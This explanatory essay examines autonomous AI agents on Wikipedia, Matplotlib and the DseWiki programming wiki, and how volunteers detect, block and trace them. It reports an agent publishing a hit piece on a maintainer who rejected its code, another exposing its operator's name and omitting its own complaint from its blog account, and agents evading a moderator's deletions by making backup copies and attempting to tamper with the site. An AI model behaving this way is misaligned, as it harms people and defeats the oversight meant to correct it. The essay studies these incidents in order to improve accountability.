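TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It created several articles, including ones on Long Bets (a site for public wagers about the future), Constitutional AI (a way of training a model on written principles) and scalable oversight (the problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors). The Wikipedian judged the Long Bets article a competent summary that might pass a casual review but not an expert's. The article now redirects to another page.

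Volunteers who review new articles flagged the writing as AI-generated on March 6. According to ForkLog, an editor called SecretSpectre noticed the articles first and contacted the account, which immediately admitted to being an AI. The agent used Anthropic's Claude and ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use a computer and online accounts on its own. It added a notice to its user page disclosing that an AI agent ran the account and accepting responsibility for checking the accuracy and sourcing of its additions.

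Lebleu, an administrator, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. The stricter guideline on AI-written text came two weeks later, but Wikipedia already prohibited unapproved bots and new articles generated from scratch with AI. During the dispute, another editor twice posted text meant to halt the underlying model, but this worked only once.

Less than a week after the block, Lebleu returned to the account's talk page to ask what the account had been for and whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. In *The Interrogation*, a March 12 blog post, TomWikiAssist gave its answer as "Bryan set a general direction; the specific articles were my choices." The operator had not reviewed the edits before they went live, and learned about them when Wikipedia's editors did.

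The agent's reply on the talk page also gave its operator's full name, which The Wikipedian says nobody had requested. Another editor asked for the operator's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts. The agent declined to identify them and, according to the agent, the editor then emailed it to ask, "Is this Bryan?"

The agent then posted what amounted to a formal complaint on its talk page. It argued that an editor had broken Wikipedia's civility rule by calling it a "clanker", a derogatory word for a robot. It also alleged harassment, saying that the text meant to halt it had interfered with its ability to take part in the discussion. It called the requests for its operator's identity an attack on a private individual. Because its account was blocked, it could not post the complaint on the administrators' noticeboard, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider doing so. An administrator responded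 by removing its access to its talk page.

This was a complaint about the editors' conduct, not an appeal against the block. The agent later called the block "fair" on its blog. In the same post, it described the editors as hostile but left out the complaint it had filed. It also posted about the case on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where another agent replied with sympathetic advice.

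404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* identified the operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, a financial company that uses AI. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026), Jacobs said important material was missing from Wikipedia and he thought the agent could do "a decent job of adding it". Most people who start an article have a similar reason, but Jacobs had not asked Wikipedia's editors whether they wanted a program to do the work.

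Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the editors' attempts to find out who was behind the account. He conceded that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience. The blog posts that looked most like a spontaneous protest may therefore have been his idea, although he apparently let the agent choose which articles to edit.

Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes him as saying that people seemed "really quite disoriented and terrified by it", and that he was trying to empathise with them. But if Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* summarises the same interview fairly, he also thought Wikipedia's editors were burying their heads in the sand. The editors had a more practical worry too. Lebleu told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and disrupt far more than a person could, even one using an LLM.

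### MJ Rathbun and Matplotlib

A month earlier, an agent had criticised an open-source maintainer by name. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, also using the name MJ Rathbun, had opened pull request 31132 at Matplotlib, the charting library, in response to a "Good first issue" about a small potential speed improvement. According to Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the pull request was clearly AI-generated, and the account's profile contained crustacean emoji of the kind associated with OpenClaw.

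Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it. Matplotlib required a human in the loop for new code, but Shambaugh also had a reason specific to this issue, which he explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He had found the possible improvement, measured it and described the solution, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. He did this to give a beginner a safe first task with a real result, and thought the effort was "wasted on ephemeral AI agents".

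The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and told him to "Judge the code, not the coder." The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun*, a page in a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, dates the incident to February 11, 2026 and says that Shambaugh disputed some of the post's claims. The agent later published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about the results.

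Some people thought Shambaugh should have judged the code. Matt Mullenweg, a co-founder of the publishing software WordPress, wrote in *Misaligned PRs* (2026) that he probably would have accepted the pull request. Matplotlib's maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine, so they would not have merged it anyway. A reader of Shambaugh's blog argued that rejecting it for that reason would have avoided the drama, and that a human contributor would also have been annoyed to waste time on a change nobody wanted.

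That is a fair criticism of the issue, which perhaps should not have been offered to beginners. But the maintainers reached this conclusion only in later discussion, so Shambaugh could not have given it as his reason for closing the pull request. As another reader replied, a human newcomer whose work proved useless could still have learned something from the maintainers' comments.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his account of events or the GitHub discussion. A Wikipedia administrator can end a complaint by closing the talk page, but Matplotlib's maintainers could do little about a post on another website, and Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply. He said he was unusually well prepared because he already knew how such agents worked and had removed his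 personal details from data brokers' records. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* nevertheless describes his decision to go public as coming "at tremendous cost to his privacy".

Nobody knew at first who ran the agent. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh used its public GitHub activity to show that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours into that stretch. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The activity pattern shows that a program was doing the work, but an operator could still have sent it one instruction at the right moment. Willison pointed out that people can easily prompt an agent to do this kind of thing while staying in full control.

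The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. In The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, they describe a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. They had told the agent to find repositories, write code, open pull requests and check regularly for replies. It used models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator gave little daily guidance beyond short messages such as "Respond how you want", and denied starting the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent mentioned negative feedback, the operator reportedly answered, "You should act more professional."

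They also published SOUL.md, the file that describes the personality an OpenClaw agent should have. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God", and its instructions were to have strong opinions, support free speech and not "stand down". One of its few limits was "Don't be an asshole." Shambaugh could easily see how those instructions might lead an agent to write a rant about someone who had rejected its code, and he believed the operator's claim that nobody had planned the attack.

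The operator apologised to Shambaugh "if this 'experiment' personally harmed you", but had let the agent run for six days after the attack and did not explain why. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. The account then became inactive.

### Whether an agent can appeal

TomWikiAssist argued in *The Interrogation* that Wikipedia's procedures assume "someone who can be reasoned with, who has standing, who persists across sessions". It said that because it was neither quite a bot nor quite a person, the policies were not written for something like it.

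This is right about appeals but much less right about bots. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, operators should answer for their bots from their own accounts, so Jacobs could have appealed but the agent could not. A blocked agent can still post an unblock request on its talk page, but the reviewer can reasonably answer that its operator needs to make it.

The operator can also meet the requirements of an appeal better than the agent can. TomWikiAssist answered questions at greater length than many blocked people do, but its account was unreliable. Gizmodo quotes it as writing that it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone flagged it, whereas The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) date its first edits to the first week of March. If they are right, it had been editing for less than a week. An LLM's explanation of an edit is also generated text,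 so it may not match what led to the edit. The operator can provide better evidence, such as the agent's instructions and a log of what it did.

An agent's promise is even less reliable, because its operator can delete any record of it. MJ Rathbun apologised and kept submitting code, and even a sincere-sounding apology would not have bound the next model the operator used. Only the operator can promise to turn the agent off or to seek approval before running it again.

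Letting agents appeal for themselves would also use up reviewers' time. If a blocked agent posted one appeal a day and an administrator needed 15 minutes to read and answer each, the appeals would take seven and a half hours of volunteer time a month. Administrators can prevent this by removing talk-page access, as they did with TomWikiAssist.

A person whom editors have mistaken for an agent needs a way to appeal. If editors ignored every message from an account they had labelled an agent, that person could never correct the mistake. An agent might also write the same denial that a person would. Wikipedia's ticket system gives such people another way to appeal. The reviewer should consider evidence such as whether the person can discuss the sources in detail, rather than judge from the appeal's prose whether a human wrote it.

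Complaints about editors' conduct, by contrast, do not depend on the complainant's promises. Wikipedia keeps a public record of talk page comments, and any uninvolved editor who thinks someone behaved badly can raise the matter. TomWikiAssist's complaint about the requests for its operator's identity therefore deserved a look, even though an agent made it. Jacobs is a person with privacy to protect, whether or not he knew the agent was arguing on his behalf.

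The complaint about "clanker" is weaker, since there may have been nobody for the word to insult. Editors should still avoid it in doubtful cases, because a human wrongly suspected of being an agent would have good reason to be offended.

### Asking about the operator without demanding a name

Wikipedia lets people edit under pseudonyms and treats publishing another editor's personal details as harassment, unless that editor has voluntarily posted them on the site. People may need this protection because they write about a violent group or live under a government that punishes dissent. But if a community never learns anything about an agent's operator, it cannot ask them to stop the agent.

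Shambaugh argues that society needs rules for identifying AI agents, tracing them to their operators and holding those operators liable. He contrasts the attack on him with an article about it in the technology publication Ars Technica, which attributed quotations to him that an AI had made up. The publication admitted the error, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers knew whom to blame, and the publication had a reputation to protect. While MJ Rathbun's operator remained unknown, nobody could put similar pressure on them. The AI Incident Database lists MJ Rathbun itself as the deployer, the party that put the system to use.

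Full traceability would be hard to combine with pseudonyms. A website cannot require legal names only from people who run agents, because it does not know in advance which accounts are agents. It would have to check everyone, including people who need pseudonyms for protection. A dishonest operator could also give a false name, so honest contributors might lose more privacy than dishonest operators.

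Wikipedia's approval procedure already offers a better compromise. A bot's user page must link to its operator's account, but that account can be pseudonymous. Other editors can then ask the operator questions, look at their past work and hold them to their promises without knowing their legal name, though a long-standing pseudonym gives more assurance than a new one. Similarly, the Linux kernel's developers require contributors to sign off with a known identity but no longer insist that it be a real name.

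Shambaugh used a form of this compromise when looking for MJ Rathbun's operator. He was willing to hear from them anonymously, but asked them to send him a unique key privately and then post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. This shows that someone controls the agent without revealing who they are. A Wikipedia administrator could ask for something similar before discussing an unblock, although an agent with access to its accounts and email might pass the test by itself.

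A pseudonym is sometimes not enough. A person seeking damages for defamation eventually needs somebody to sue. Wikipedia's editors need some personal information to enforce the paid-editing rule, which requires people to disclose their employer, client and affiliation. An operator who runs an agent for a company should have to disclose that connection too. But a volunteer project can leave the search for a legal name to courts and the police, since it only needs to stop the account and decide whether to let it return.

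By this standard, Lebleu's question about who chose the edits was reasonable, because the answer helps show whether another agent from the same operator would do the same thing. Asking for a LinkedIn profile sought more than Wikipedia needed. An editor could instead have asked the operator to log in to an account of their own and reply there.

TomWikiAssist had already published a full name for its operator. If operators are responsible for everything their agents post, Jacobs had arguably disclosed his name voluntarily. But he may not have known that the agent would publish it, and editors could not be sure at the time that it was right. LLMs invent plausible details, so another agent might name a stranger or a celebrity. Editors can avoid harming that person by treating any name an agent supplies as unconfirmed and private until the person named comes forward.

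### How much it matters who chose

One participant in Wikipedia's Village Pump discussion would treat an agent and a person posing as one in the same way, which is clearly right when deciding whether to block. Unapproved automated editing and generated articles break the rules in both cases, and an administrator who waits to find out whether a person or an agent chose each edit allows more of these edits.

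Appeals work in mostly the same way whether the blocked account is run by an agent or by a person pretending to be one. The person can drop the pretence and appeal as themselves, and an agent's operator can come forward from another account. In both cases, the reviewer wants to hear from a person who can control what the blocked account does next.

Shambaugh similarly thinks it matters less than many people believe whether the operator ordered the attack on him. If the operator did, people now have a cheap and almost untraceable tool for harassment. If the agent acted on its own, software is attacking people who get in its way. Both possibilities worry him, and he sees the same need for accountability in either case.

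A commenter on Shambaugh's blog objected that "who actually did it is very important", and thought it far more likely that a person had wanted to punish him. On this view, people benefit from making their own bad behaviour hard to distinguish from a program's mistakes, because they can present deliberate harm as an innocent error. The operator's later account makes a direct order to the agent less likely, but the operator also has the most to gain from denying one.

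Shambaugh and the commenter are each right about a different decision. A maintainer doesn't need to know who chose to write an abusive post before locking the conversation, but does need to know before sanctioning the operator. When Wikipedia's administrators stop a malfunctioning bot, they usually leave its operator free to edit by hand. An operator who deliberately used an agent to harass another editor should lose that freedom too. Someone who gave careless instructions might keep it on condition that they run no more agents without approval.

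The operator usually holds the evidence of whether an agent acted alone. If operators received a lighter sanction when it had, those who had ordered the behaviour would have a good reason to lie. Wikipedia's administrators face the same problem when people claim that a younger brother made the offending edits. They seldom accept the excuse, partly because they can't check it and partly because someone who can't control their account shouldn't have it unblocked anyway.

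The same approach works for agents. Operators should answer for whatever their agents do, and anyone who wants leniency should have to supply the evidence for it. This is a little harsh on a careful operator whose agent does something nobody could have foreseen. But the operator chose to run the agent unattended, and volunteers who had no say in that choice have to clean up after it.

In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, MJ Rathbun argued against holding an operator responsible as if they were an employee's boss, because a boss can correct, retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little more than add a note to the agent's instructions. It also said that its operator's instruction not to waste effort arguing with maintainers came only after the attack on Shambaugh. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused, since the agent also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself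 this guidance.

The comparison with an employer strengthens the case for holding the operator responsible. An operator can rewrite an agent's instructions, take away its passwords or switch it off at any moment, which is more control than any employer has over an employee. MJ Rathbun's operator could have taken any of these steps on the day of the attack but waited six days. Advice given only afterwards also shows that the operator had not taken this precaution beforehand.

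Operators often only partly choose what their agents do. Jacobs set a general direction, left the articles to the agent and might have suggested the blog posts. MJ Rathbun's operator denied ordering the attack but published instructions that made it more likely. The agent may have written some of those instructions itself, because SOUL.md included the instruction that the file was "yours to evolve". Shambaugh had asked for the file's history because a single version cannot show whether the operator or the agent wrote "Don't stand down."

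## Agents that hide or return under new accounts

TomWikiAssist admitted to being an AI as soon as an editor asked. Other agents may stay silent, and an operator whose agent has lost one account can usually open another within minutes. Wikipedia's editors use the term "sockpuppet" for an extra account used to deceive others, and they were looking for sockpuppets long before LLMs existed. *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports almost 28,000 known "sockmasters", users who ran two or more accounts to deceive others.

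Wikipedia allows second accounts for honest reasons. For example, a chemist with an illness might edit articles about it under a name their colleagues don't know. The rules forbid using extra accounts to get around a block or to pose as several people in a discussion. If one person controls four of the six accounts in a debate about deleting an article, the other two participants think they are outnumbered, although they are the majority.

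### How volunteers link accounts

Suppose an administrator blocks an account for adding flattering paragraphs to an article on a small hotel chain. Two days later, a new account restores one of the paragraphs, repeats a misspelling from the blocked account's edit summaries and edits during the same hours each evening. Wikipedia publishes every edit and its time, so anyone can notice the resemblance. An editor who suspects a link can open a case on the sockpuppet investigations page, filed under the oldest account so that later suspects join the same record. The editor has to link to the edits and explain how they are alike. According to Wikipedia's guide to filing sockpuppet cases, administrators and others with experience of sockpuppetry then decide whether to act.

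Outsiders can also use public edit histories to investigate hidden editing. In January 2026, the journalist Claire Wilmot reported that Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, had used a contractor to edit Wikipedia deceptively for its clients over about a decade. Wilmot told Mantzarlis the edit histories helped corroborate what human sources had said. Portland said it strictly follows social media platforms' guidelines.

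If the edits leave some doubt, the editor can ask for a technical check. A small group of trusted volunteers, called checkusers, can use the CheckUser tool to see the IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections) an account has edited from and some details of its browser. The site keeps this data for only about three months. A match is rarely conclusive, since everyone in a student hall may share an address, but it can strengthen a case that already looks strong.

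Under the rules on Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page, checkusers run a check only if somebody has submitted clear evidence from the accounts' behaviour. They do not publicly connect a named account with an IP address except in extremely rare circumstances, so the accused can dispute the comparison of edits but cannot inspect the technical evidence. This makes the process less fair, but publishing the address could help a hostile government find an editor.

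Editors must post other evidence on the investigation page, where anyone can challenge it, unless it is private. According to an older copy of the page, editors should send emails, logs and other sensitive material to the checkusers instead. Anyone can compare public edits without going through a checkuser, even though someone's editing hours can hint at their time zone and working life. The main limit on these comparisons is Wikipedia's rule against publishing other editors' personal details.

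Network evidence used to be partly public too, because anyone who edited without logging in appeared under their IP address. In November 2025, English Wikipedia began giving these editors temporary accounts. Only administrators and editors with a special right can see the IP addresses behind the accounts, according to The Signpost. *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* (Sifaoui, 2025) describes a privacy policy update that December, which restated that people with access may use the addresses only to investigate and deal with vandalism, harassment, spam and other abuse. Temporary accounts protect honest people, but fewer volunteers can now notice when several logged-out editors share a connection.

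The CheckUser tool also logs its own use. In May 2025, English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that oversees checkusers, learned that a Wikimedia Foundation employee had run a large number of checks. The committee raised its concerns with the Foundation, which explained the reason in confidence and began looking into it internally, according to The Signpost. Volunteers could therefore question even the organisation that runs the servers, but other editors could not read the explanation and had to trust the committee's judgment of it.

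Wikimedia's developers have been working on a way to point checkusers to accounts that might need investigating. On Wikimedia Phabricator, their task tracker, they called these "suspicious accounts" in mid-August 2025 and "suggested investigations" ten days later. The new name is better because a program's suggestion is only a reason to start investigating.

### Sixteen OpenStreetMap accounts with one supervisor

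Linked accounts can belong to different people. In an older OpenStreetMap case, Frederik Ramm of the DWG blocked 16 accounts for four days with a single message. Other mappers had complained about the accounts' data sources and about edits traced from outdated or misaligned aerial images. The accounts had also made 60,000 edits in a few months without revealing who had assigned the work. They said "we are a small team improving OSM", but Ramm found this insufficient and told them all to stop and have their team leader or supervisor contact the DWG.

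The 60,000 edits were spread across 16 accounts, an average of 3,750 each, which an enthusiastic hobbyist could manage. The scale became obvious only when somebody added up the edits from all the accounts. Ramm did not have to establish how many people were behind the accounts, because the message was for whoever was in charge.

The DWG has since applied the same reasoning to a single account. In a block with a 2025 case number, Philip Barnes wrote that the user appeared to be part of an organised edit that was not following the guidelines, and that its suspected members were copying from sources without open data. The block was for seven months and would not end until the user had also logged in.

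An operator with 16 agents is in much the same position as a supervisor with 16 mappers, so this approach should work for agents too, if the operator reads the message. But blocking a whole group makes it more likely that at least one account is blocked by mistake. If volunteers were 95% sure about each account and their errors were independent, the chance that all 16 belonged to the team would be only 44%. This is a good reason to keep a group block short, or to lift it for any member who can explain their own work.

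### HermeneuticMind and later cases

On March 19, 2026, the day before Wikipedia's editors accepted their stricter guideline on AI-written text, some of them reported a second suspected agent to the administrators' noticeboard. According to The Wikipedian, the account, HermeneuticMind, was making LLM-generated edits to a range of articles, ignoring warnings and using residential proxies, which relay traffic through ordinary households' internet connections. Unlike TomWikiAssist, it stopped without arguing, and an administrator blocked it. The Wikipedian does not name an operator.

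These observations do not prove that an agent ran the account. A person pasting from a chatbot could have made the same edits, many people ignore warnings, and some use proxies for privacy. Ordinary editors cannot see a registered account's IP address, so the remark about proxies presumably came from someone with access to network data. Editors could stop the account without knowing whether an agent ran it, but they would need to know much more to recognise its operator under another name.

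The Wikipedian thought neither agent was particularly hard to catch. Agents that are easy to catch are more likely to become known, so we can't infer much from these two cases about how many agents have gone unnoticed.

The agents that the Wikimedia Foundation reported on in October 2026 took more work to find. Almost all their edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, practice pages that general readers do not see, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Greig explains that the Foundation looked for them only after reports that agents had misused other websites. It published a list of the edits but said only that it believed OpenAI had operated the agents. It was concerned about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". The Foundation has security staff and server logs, which ordinary volunteers lack.

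The account names don't prove who operated the agents either, because anyone can put a company's name in a username. On DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki that outside researchers investigated, roughly half the agents' accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Even so, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described the agents only as "believed to be OpenAI's".

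### Why shared models weaken the evidence

*Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024), by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, suggested using software to find accounts whose edits were extremely similar in meaning and then having human investigators examine them. This is a reasonable way to find one person behind several accounts, but it is less reliable when thousands of people use the same few AI models.

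The rarer a shared trait is, the stronger the evidence that two accounts have the same operator. Suppose a fraction *f* of all accounts have some trait, and accounts with the same operator either all have it or all lack it. Two accounts with the same operator will both have the trait with probability *f*, while two unrelated accounts will both have it with probability *f*². Finding the trait in both accounts therefore multiplies the odds of a common operator by *f* ÷ *f*², or 1/*f*.

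An investigator might start with a 1% chance that two accounts have the same operator. If both accounts make a misspelling that only one editor in 500 makes, the odds are multiplied by 500, and the investigator should then be about 83% sure. A shared phrase is much weaker evidence if a popular model gives it to one account in five, because it multiplies the odds by only five and should leave the investigator about 5% sure.

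Differences in style have also become weaker evidence that accounts have different operators, because one operator can run several agents on different models or with different instructions. A single agent can also change from one day to the next. The Wikipedian reports that an editor found evidence in TomWikiAssist's public code history that its operator had changed the code between the two attempts to halt it.

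Edit timing is also less reliable for telling whether two accounts share an operator. Simultaneous work on two long articles used to suggest two people, because one person can hardly write both at once, but one operator's agents can work in parallel and through the night. Network data can mislead too, because unrelated operators may rent servers from the same company, and investigators can't reliably locate an operator who connects through a proxy.

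An account's apparent purpose is better evidence that it is linked to another account, but it is convincing only if few other people would share that purpose. Two accounts that restore the same deleted paragraph about an obscure hotel are probably connected, whichever person or model wrote it. But if two strangers tell the same model to improve Wikipedia's coverage of AI safety, their agents might well choose some of the same articles and make some of the same mistakes.

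Volunteers can block an unapproved agent without linking it to any other account. They need such a link mainly to find accounts that nobody has caught yet or to work out how many people are really taking part in a discussion.

### Why one party can pose as many

Computer scientists call the creation of many false identities a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur at Microsoft Research, showed why this is so hard to prevent in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store data or perform calculations for one another. Such a network might keep copies of a file on five machines in case one fails, but if a single attacker is posing as all five, the network has only one copy.

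Douceur separates entities, the actual participants, from identities, the names they present. A participant that receives only messages must work out whether two names belong to different entities. If no trusted authority can confirm this, it can test each name directly or rely on names it has already accepted.

A direct test of whether two accounts belong to different entities must set a task that one entity could not do for both at once, such as solving two hard computational puzzles within a time limit. But an attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants. A website that wants to admit people with old phones must set puzzles that an old phone can solve, and a powerful server can solve many of them within the time limit.

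The tests must also run at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use the same computer to pass one test after another, for any number of accounts. Wikipedia's newcomers arrive at all hours, so it could not test them all together.

If any three accepted members can vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who controls three accounts can admit as many more as they like. Members also have to coordinate when they test newcomers. If 3,000 honest members run their tests at different times under the same rule, even an attacker with no more resources than the weakest participant could get separate groups of three to vouch for 1,000 accounts.

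*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which categorised 90 papers, concluded that there was no general solution. The papers most often proposed some kind of resource test, although Douceur had already shown that such tests could not prevent the attack in practice.

Wikipedia has some advantages over Douceur's network. Its volunteers can look at years of edits and conversations, and some have met in person. Internet providers also serve as a partial authority because they assign the addresses that checkusers compare. Douceur calls this implicit certification and warns that an apparently unrelated change, such as a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, can undermine it. Residential proxies cause the same problem for checkusers, who never controlled access to household connections.

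### Why cheap names make newcomers suspect

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens to trust when people can discard a bad reputation by changing their name. In its model, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both defect, neither gets anything. Everyone can see each name's record, but nobody can see who is using the name.

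If names are permanent, players can welcome newcomers and refuse to cooperate with anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. A player who cheats then gains a point now but loses at least as much later. If players can change names freely, a cheat can take 2 points, change names and be welcomed as a newcomer again in the next round.

The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single defection. This works only if nobody makes a mistake or acts maliciously, since one defection would end cooperation for the whole community. A more robust solution is for established players to sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to put up with it until they have a record of their own. People then try to keep a good reputation, because starting again under a new name would mean going through the same treatment.

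Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can do substantially better. If a fraction α of the players leave each round and newcomers replace them, the best average payoff is about

1 − α/(2 − α)

points per round. With 10% turnover, that is about 0.95 instead of 1. The loss looks small, but newcomers bear it first, including all those who have never cheated anyone.

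English Wikipedia's four-day wait before a new account can create articles is a mild version of these dues. Established players in the model benefit from the dues, but no Wikipedia editor gains anything when a newcomer waits. For this reason, Friedman and Resnick found slow starts of this kind less efficient than dues that veterans can collect. Wikipedia's editors might reasonably answer that the delay gives them time to look at an account's first edits.

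An entry fee, which may seem fairer, is hard to set when players differ in wealth. In one of their examples, a unit of money is worth one point to a poor player and a hundredth of a point to a wealthy one, and players can expect to stay for ten rounds. A wealthy cheat gains one extra point by defecting, so the fee has to be at least 100 units to cancel that gain. A poor player would lose 100 points by paying this fee and gain only about 10 from the game, so the fee would keep out every poor player, honest or not.

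Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a pseudonym that a person can obtain only once in each community. They compare the process, which would use encryption in practice, to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. A trusted intermediary checks the sender's identity and confirms that they have not applied before, then signs the outside. The carbon paper copies the signature onto a letter inside, which contains the chosen pseudonym. The intermediary knows that the person has a pseudonym but not what it is.

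Friedman and Resnick's solution would preserve privacy while making a ban hard to escape. An operator could still lend their pseudonym to an agent, but would lose it if the community banned the agent. The solution depends on an intermediary that can reliably recognise every person in the world and that all of them trust. Such an intermediary would be hard to find, and Douceur's network has no authority of this kind.

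### When it pays to come back

An operator interested only in profit will keep creating accounts as long as each one earns more before it is blocked than it costs to create. Suppose an agent makes 30 edits a day advertising a shop, and each edit is worth 10 cents to its operator. If volunteers take three days to block the account, the operator earns $9. If the account costs $1 in computing and setup, the profit is $8.

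Volunteers can reduce what an agent's operator gains from a new account by blocking it sooner, or make new accounts more expensive by asking newcomers to complete practice tasks. As a hypothetical example, each task might take a person half an hour and cost an agent's operator 50 cents in computing.

| Measure | Gain per account | Cost per account | Does returning pay? | Effect on honest newcomers |
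|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block after three days | $9.00 | $1.00 | Yes | None beyond the existing risk of a mistaken block |
| Block after six hours | $0.75 | $1.00 | No | Less time to explain before a block |
| One practice task, block after three days | $9.00 | $1.50 | Yes | Half an hour's work |
| 17 practice tasks, block after three days | $9.00 | $9.50 | No | Eight and a half hours' work |

Few people would complete 17 tasks to be allowed to correct an encyclopedia in their spare time. Faster blocks look much better in this example, but they depend on volunteers recognising the agent within six hours. Quick reverts would also reduce the gain from an advertisement, because fewer people would see it.

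The figures don't apply to every operator. Someone who runs an agent out of curiosity may not return even if returning is cheap, and an operator who wants to damage a rival may return at a loss. Requiring extra work to make returning more expensive also becomes a worse option as computing gets cheaper. If the price of each practice task fell from 50 cents to 5, a community would need to require more than 160 tasks to make returning unprofitable, and these would take an honest newcomer over 80 hours.

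## What happens when agents arrive in numbers

Agents can overwhelm a project simply by contributing faster than volunteers can check, even if they don't hide or return under new names. Suppose a small wiki receives 400 new entries a day and its only moderator needs a minute to check each one. Checking them all would take 6 hours and 40 minutes a day. If the moderator has only two hours a day, they can check 120 entries, so the backlog grows by 280 a day and reaches 8,400 after 30 days. Clearing it would take another 70 days, even if no new entries arrived.

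Queues become long well before contributions exceed what reviewers can handle, because contributions arrive unevenly and a reviewer can't use a quiet Tuesday to check what comes in on Friday. A standard model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, assumes a single reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary randomly. If ρ is the average rate of arrival divided by the rate at which the reviewer can work, the average number of contributions waiting or under review is

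ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

A project that has coped for years can fall badly behind after a fairly small increase in submissions. A reviewer who is busy 80% of the time has an average of four contributions waiting or under review. If submissions rise by 19%, the reviewer is busy 95% of the time and the average rises to 19. Once submissions arrive as fast as the reviewer can process them, the backlog never stops growing.

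On a wiki, the delay also determines how much unchecked material is public. When the length of the queue is steady, it equals the number of entries that arrive each day multiplied by the average wait in days. With 400 entries a day and an average wait of 15 days, readers can see 6,000 unchecked entries.

### One moderator and 13,000 edits in a week

A worse case than this example came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents left thousands of messages on DseWiki, a largely dormant programming wiki. KIberblick's *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (2026) points out that the 25-year-old wiki is based in Graz, Austria, although news reports called it a German website.

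The agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on May 11 and succeeded on May 24, according to the technology site tbreak. At first they mostly posted lists of links. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates the moderator's first clean-up to June 2. Activity rose sharply on June 16, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week.

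OpenAI was testing the agents on timed series of questions that required figures from public statistics sites (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026, *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*). Agents that had got further in a test wrote down the questions and their answers for others taking the same one, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. They were not trying to improve or damage the wiki.

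Thirteen thousand edits in a week is nearly 1,860 a day. Checking them at a minute each would take 31 hours of work a day, or about four people working full-time shifts. The moderator could go faster by deleting whole pages and, unlike Wikipedia's patrollers, had little good work to separate from the rest, because hardly any people were using the wiki. Even so, deleting all 4,579 pages in the data that De Marzo and colleagues analysed, which cover four wikis, would take about 76 hours at a minute each.

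On June 19, agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they began making backup copies under names that came last in the alphabet. One posted a notice giving the location of its copy. Researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself, which one expert considered attempted hacking, according to medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026).

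By the end of June 22, only 292 of 4,024 pages (about 7%) had been deleted by the moderator and not recreated by an agent. The moderator eventually removed almost all of the pages, but the median page stayed up for about 15 days. Pages had usually served their purpose long before then, since the median time between a page's first and last edit was about an hour.

Blocking accounts would not have helped much either. The agents used 3,099 usernames and made about five edits under each. The median username was active for two hours, so a moderator who looked at the wiki once a day would mostly have blocked accounts the agents had already stopped using.

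The pages that had not been deleted probably attracted more edits. When an agent added to a page it had not edited before, it chose one from the last 100 lines of the wiki's list of recent changes 89% of the time. A page that took up a fifth of those lines was chosen about a fifth of the time, and each new edit put it back at the top. Deleting the most recently edited pages first might therefore have disrupted the agents more than deleting pages in alphabetical order, though nobody tested this. De Marzo and colleagues could reconstruct what the agents could see, but not what they read.

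The agents stopped on June 22, apart from a burst of edits on another subject on July 1 and 2. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut them down. This seems likely, because the moderator's deletions had not slowed the agents much and more than nine in ten of their pages were still there. Unlike the moderator, who could only delete what the agents had written, OpenAI could switch them all off at once.

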